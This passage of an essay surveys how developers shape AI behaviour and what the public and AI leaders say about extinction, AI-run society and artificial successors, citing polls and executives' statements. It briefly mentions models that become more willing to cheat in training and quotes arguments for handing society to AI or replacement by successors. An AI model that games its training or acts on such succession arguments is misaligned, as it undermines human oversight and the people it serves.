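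Developers can't yet set a model's behaviour exactly. Several publish rules for how their models should act, and *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models followed their own developer's rules, using a model from the same company as the judge. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, OpenAI 76 per cent and Google 64 per cent. Some failures came from badly written rules. For example, judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule asked for only generic safety advice.

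The rules also change. OpenAI says it looks no more than three months ahead when writing its own, and Anthropic expects important changes to the document describing Claude's character. A successor built decades from now might have nothing in common with either. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones. This is plausible because later models learn partly from text written by and about earlier models. If so, a company's choices today about how Claude or GPT should treat a rude customer could have some effect on the character of an artificial successor.

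Researchers have begun to measure how traits become more or less common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a mathematical framework that splits each change into the pressures that caused it, somewhat as biologists work out why a gene is spreading. Developers who found that a model had become more willing to cheat could use such measurements to look for the part of its training that rewarded cheating, and remove it before building the next model.

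## What the public and AI developers say they want

Developers can change an AI's traits in training, but most of the people who would live with the result don't work for an AI company. Psychologists and polling firms have asked some of these people how bad human extinction would be and whether they would accept a world run by AI, but have hardly ever asked about humanity being replaced by something better.

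### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. People who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad". Parfit thought the second difference was greater but predicted that most people would choose the first.

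Schubert and colleagues split a British sample of 1,251 people into five groups. The first group read the plain version. The second read about zebras instead of people, and the third about a catastrophe that made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth got a reminder to think about the long term. The fifth read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated this with 855 Americans. They also gave the first and last versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as Parfit expected.

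| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right, but the low figures in the first row don't show that people care little about the future. The first difference contains four times as many deaths as the second. If every death counts equally, someone should choose the second only if they think losing humanity's whole future is worse than the deaths of a further 60 per cent of the population, or about five billion people. Someone who thought that loss was as bad as four billion deaths would still choose the first, and so would not be counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

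Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims of a catastrophe and overlook the long term. Some participants considered versions in which the catastrophe killed zebras, or made people sterile instead of killing them. These versions made the immediate harm less upsetting, and more participants then judged the difference between losing most of the population and losing all of it to be greater than the difference between losing none and losing most. The increase for sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. Reminding participants to consider the long-term consequences roughly doubled the share who gave this answer in both countries.

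The last version is the most relevant to a successor, but it described a future that was both wonderful and human. It also told participants that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost. A good successor might keep that knowledge and have the wonderful future too, so participants who cared mainly about happy lives might accept a successor, while those who cared about human lives would not. Psychologists could separate the two groups by adding a fourth outcome, in which everyone dies and happier beings take over, but they do not seem to have run that experiment.

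Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69 and 66 per cent said it would be bad, and about 7 per cent said it would be good. Among 143 people in China, 70 per cent said it would be bad and 9 per cent said it would be good. The rest said it would be neither.

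The reasons against human extinction that participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. A good successor that arrived peacefully would avoid the pain and might preserve much of the progress. Most participants pictured a catastrophe full of suffering, so their answers are weaker evidence of how they would judge a peaceful ending. But on average they tended to think extinction would be bad even without suffering.

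Arguments from expected value, like Bostrom's, seem to have little effect on people's priorities. The median American in the smaller sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and thought it would have to be 30 per cent before prevention became society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked some of them to think first about a risk to everyone in a city of a million. This cut the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Neither this exercise nor a short course in expected value made people more inclined to put preventing extinction ahead of health care or education.

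Support for reducing the risk of extinction depended heavily on whether respondents had to weigh it against other issues. In the smaller American sample, 63 per cent agreed that it should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. When the other American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

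Surveys of what people expect are older. In a web survey reported in *Beliefs about human extinction* (Tonn 2009), 45 per cent of almost 600 people believed that humans would become extinct, though the results don't show whether they minded. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, while others put it 5,000 or more years away. Secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. Older people and those who thought humans had little control over their future were also more likely to expect it.

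### Polls on AI and human survival

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults published by Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

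These answers measure fear, and people can fear extinction for different reasons. One person may dread her children's deaths, while another may dread the end of everything humans have made. A successor that preserved human culture might reassure the second person but would not reassure the first.

### Polls on AI in charge

In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published these results:

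| Position | Share of Americans |
|---|---:|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans making all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

Handover is clearly unpopular, but the other 41 per cent would not necessarily welcome a world run by superintelligent AI, since some of them may have been undecided. On a separate question about a world without work, 65 per cent were opposed, 20 per cent in favour and 15 per cent unsure.

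Teslo, who opposes handover, argues that Americans are rejecting even AI "gone right", not just AI that kills them. She thinks they sense that they would lose the bargaining power they now get from working and helping to run institutions. This is plausible, but the percentages would be the same if people didn't believe that a superintelligent ruler would treat them well.

Other polls also show support for human control of AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But a similar share said the same about protecting workers, and respondents didn't have to choose between the two. Coleman and colleagues' findings suggest that support for human control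 might look weaker if people had to rank it against cheaper medicine or a cure for cancer.

Americans held similar views before the latest models appeared. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 people for the Sentience Institute in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2023, 63 per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI.

In that year 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, while in 2026, 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. These figures don't show that opposition has grown, because the earlier question was about AI that can feel. Someone could support rights for a machine that suffers and still oppose them for a chatbot.

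Wording also affects answers to more general questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37 per cent of people chose it, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The shares varied across surveys, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

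### Arguments about protectors and successors

Polls rarely record the reasoning behind people's opinions. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examines the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of whom are prominent in AI. An updated version covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models broke the guests' remarks into chains of reasoning from premises to a conclusion, and grouped the chains that relied on the same mechanism. The researchers then sorted these groups under broader questions, including whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor.

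On that question they counted 20 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones. The most common optimistic argument, from five speakers, was that AI could deal with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other threats to human survival. Four speakers argued that machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died. The most common pessimistic argument, from six speakers, was that AI would make humans obsolete and replace them as the dominant species. Two speakers feared that all consciousness would end, leaving a world without value.

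Guests on both sides agreed that machines can hibernate and repair themselves, while human bodies are fragile. They disagreed about whether the machines' survival would count as humanity's. Some thought this was good news because something of humanity would last, while others thought it was bad news because humans themselves would not.

Truong and colleagues conclude that disputes about existential risk are mostly not about values. When they compared optimistic and pessimistic chains, 66 per cent of the basic disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and only 11 per cent were about what is good or bad. This may be less true of disputes about succession, which they describe as a clash of forecasts and evaluations. The counts don't measure how common any view is, because Fridman chose the guests and one guest could supply several chains.

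### What developers have said

The heads of AI companies have reasons to choose their words carefully, so their statements may not reflect what they want. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they fear it feeds a public backlash.

Elon Musk posted his remark about the "biological bootloader" on 5 October 2026. The AI critic Gary Marcus took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Posts reproduced by Torres show that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, read it in much the same way. But Musk wrote only that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success, which is compatible with humans surviving. He has also said that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", and he backs technology that links brains to computers so that people can keep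 some advantage. It is hard to tell whether he prefers a future in which humans have no further role, one in which they live on without control, or one in which enhanced brains might let them keep some control.

Castro reports that in November Sam Altman called the gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" while speaking alongside OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit. The Next Web reports that on 30 November the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Taken literally, that statement puts human control above every benefit superintelligence could bring, including the cures for ageing that Bostrom's argument for speed depends on. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has also written that people should not accept a handover of society to AI.

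Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejected handover on 25 November, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and should not build its own successors without meaningful human supervision, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage without substantially changing what they build.

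The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Mills lists several of them. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. A court case also revealed an old company slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

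The February remark fits his denial fairly well, since letting an AI drive an ambulance is very different from letting it govern. He has also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide less well. The passage about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. But he presented it as one possibility, and said that the AIs' choices might derive from human values. The slogan on the slide is weak evidence of a plan, and the slide is several years old.

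Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Williams, writing on 5 December, was unconvinced, partly because he thinks other Anthropic leaders support handover much more explicitly. If he is right, their support is better evidence about the company than about Amodei.

### How common support for handover is among insiders

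Williams also cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and her claim that the view is more common inside AI companies. The estimate did not come from a survey. Teslo published it in an essay three weeks after moving to San Francisco, and the people she met there may not be typical of researchers elsewhere.

It is also unclear who should count as a supporter. One developer told Teslo that he didn't prefer handover but could see no other option once superintelligence existed. Ball told Mills that expecting handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that people who expect it don't always think it would be good. If the estimate includes people like that developer, it partly measures resignation. A survey could ask AI researchers separately what they expect and what they want.

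Support for replacement seems much rarer. Teslo has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she doesn't think this view is common, even in San Francisco.

### What opinion can and cannot settle

Public opinion is most directly relevant to whether handing control of society to an AI would be legitimate. If a company did so tomorrow, it could not honestly claim that Americans had agreed. It also could not claim to speak for humanity, because nearly all these polls come from the United States, which has only about 4 per cent of the world's population.

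A favourable poll would not be enough either. Answering a question takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything. In the study by Schubert and colleagues, describing a wonderful future more than tripled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. A company that wanted public approval for handover could commission equally attractive descriptions. Real consent would require people to hear the objections too, and to be able to refuse. Even a large majority could not justify replacement, because living people have claims that others cannot vote away.

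Opinion can't settle which future would be better. Universal approval would not make an artificial successor conscious, and its members might live very happily even if everyone objected. Majorities have accepted terrible things, including slavery. Surveys also can't include the beings with the most at stake, future humans and the successors themselves. AI researchers' work helps them judge whether people could keep control of a superintelligence, but it gives them no special authority on whether people should want to be ruled by one.

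Replacement would leave no humans, but after a handover billions of people would have to live under the AI's rule, so what they want also affects how good the result would be. If most of them resented that rule, their lives would go worse even if the AI ran the hospitals perfectly.
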